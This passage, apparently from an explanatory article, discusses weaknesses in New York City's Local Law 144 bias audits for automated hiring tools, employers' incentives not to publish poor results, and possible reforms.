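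Many of the problems have practical solutions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public repository, keep old audits available, use a standard machine-readable format, and identify the version of the tool. They also recommend testing for bias against more groups. The rules could require audits to report results for each position, the number of selected applicants whose demographic group is unknown, and selection rates at the cut-off the employer uses.

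Critics reply that a weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it. One vendor said its audit ensured that its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

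A second objection, which better formatting would not answer, is that employers have an incentive not to publish low ratios. Publishing one gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while staying silent risks a fairly small fine. If publishing adds two percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000. Even if the fine for staying silent is the full $547,500, silence is cheaper unless the chance of that fine is above 18%. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to stay silent for this reason. Employers with good results would then be the most likely to publish, and a reader who compares employers could end up avoiding those that were honest about poor results.

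Legislators could change this calculation by raising the fines and checking more employers, or by limiting the use of published audits in court. Limiting their use would encourage disclosure but also take evidence away from applicants who have suffered discrimination. Alternatively, employers could file detailed results confidentially with a regulator that has the staff to analyse them. Applicants would see less, though the students' searches suggest they see very little now.

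The evidence against Local Law 144 mostly concerns its design, especially the employer's freedom to decide whether the law applies. It is not strong evidence against mandatory audits in general, because nobody has tried a version with a clear scope, complete data and active enforcement. But supporters can't show that the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it has, because they can't observe employers that publish nothing. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study identifies which employers use these tools, researchers could calculate what share of those employers comply.
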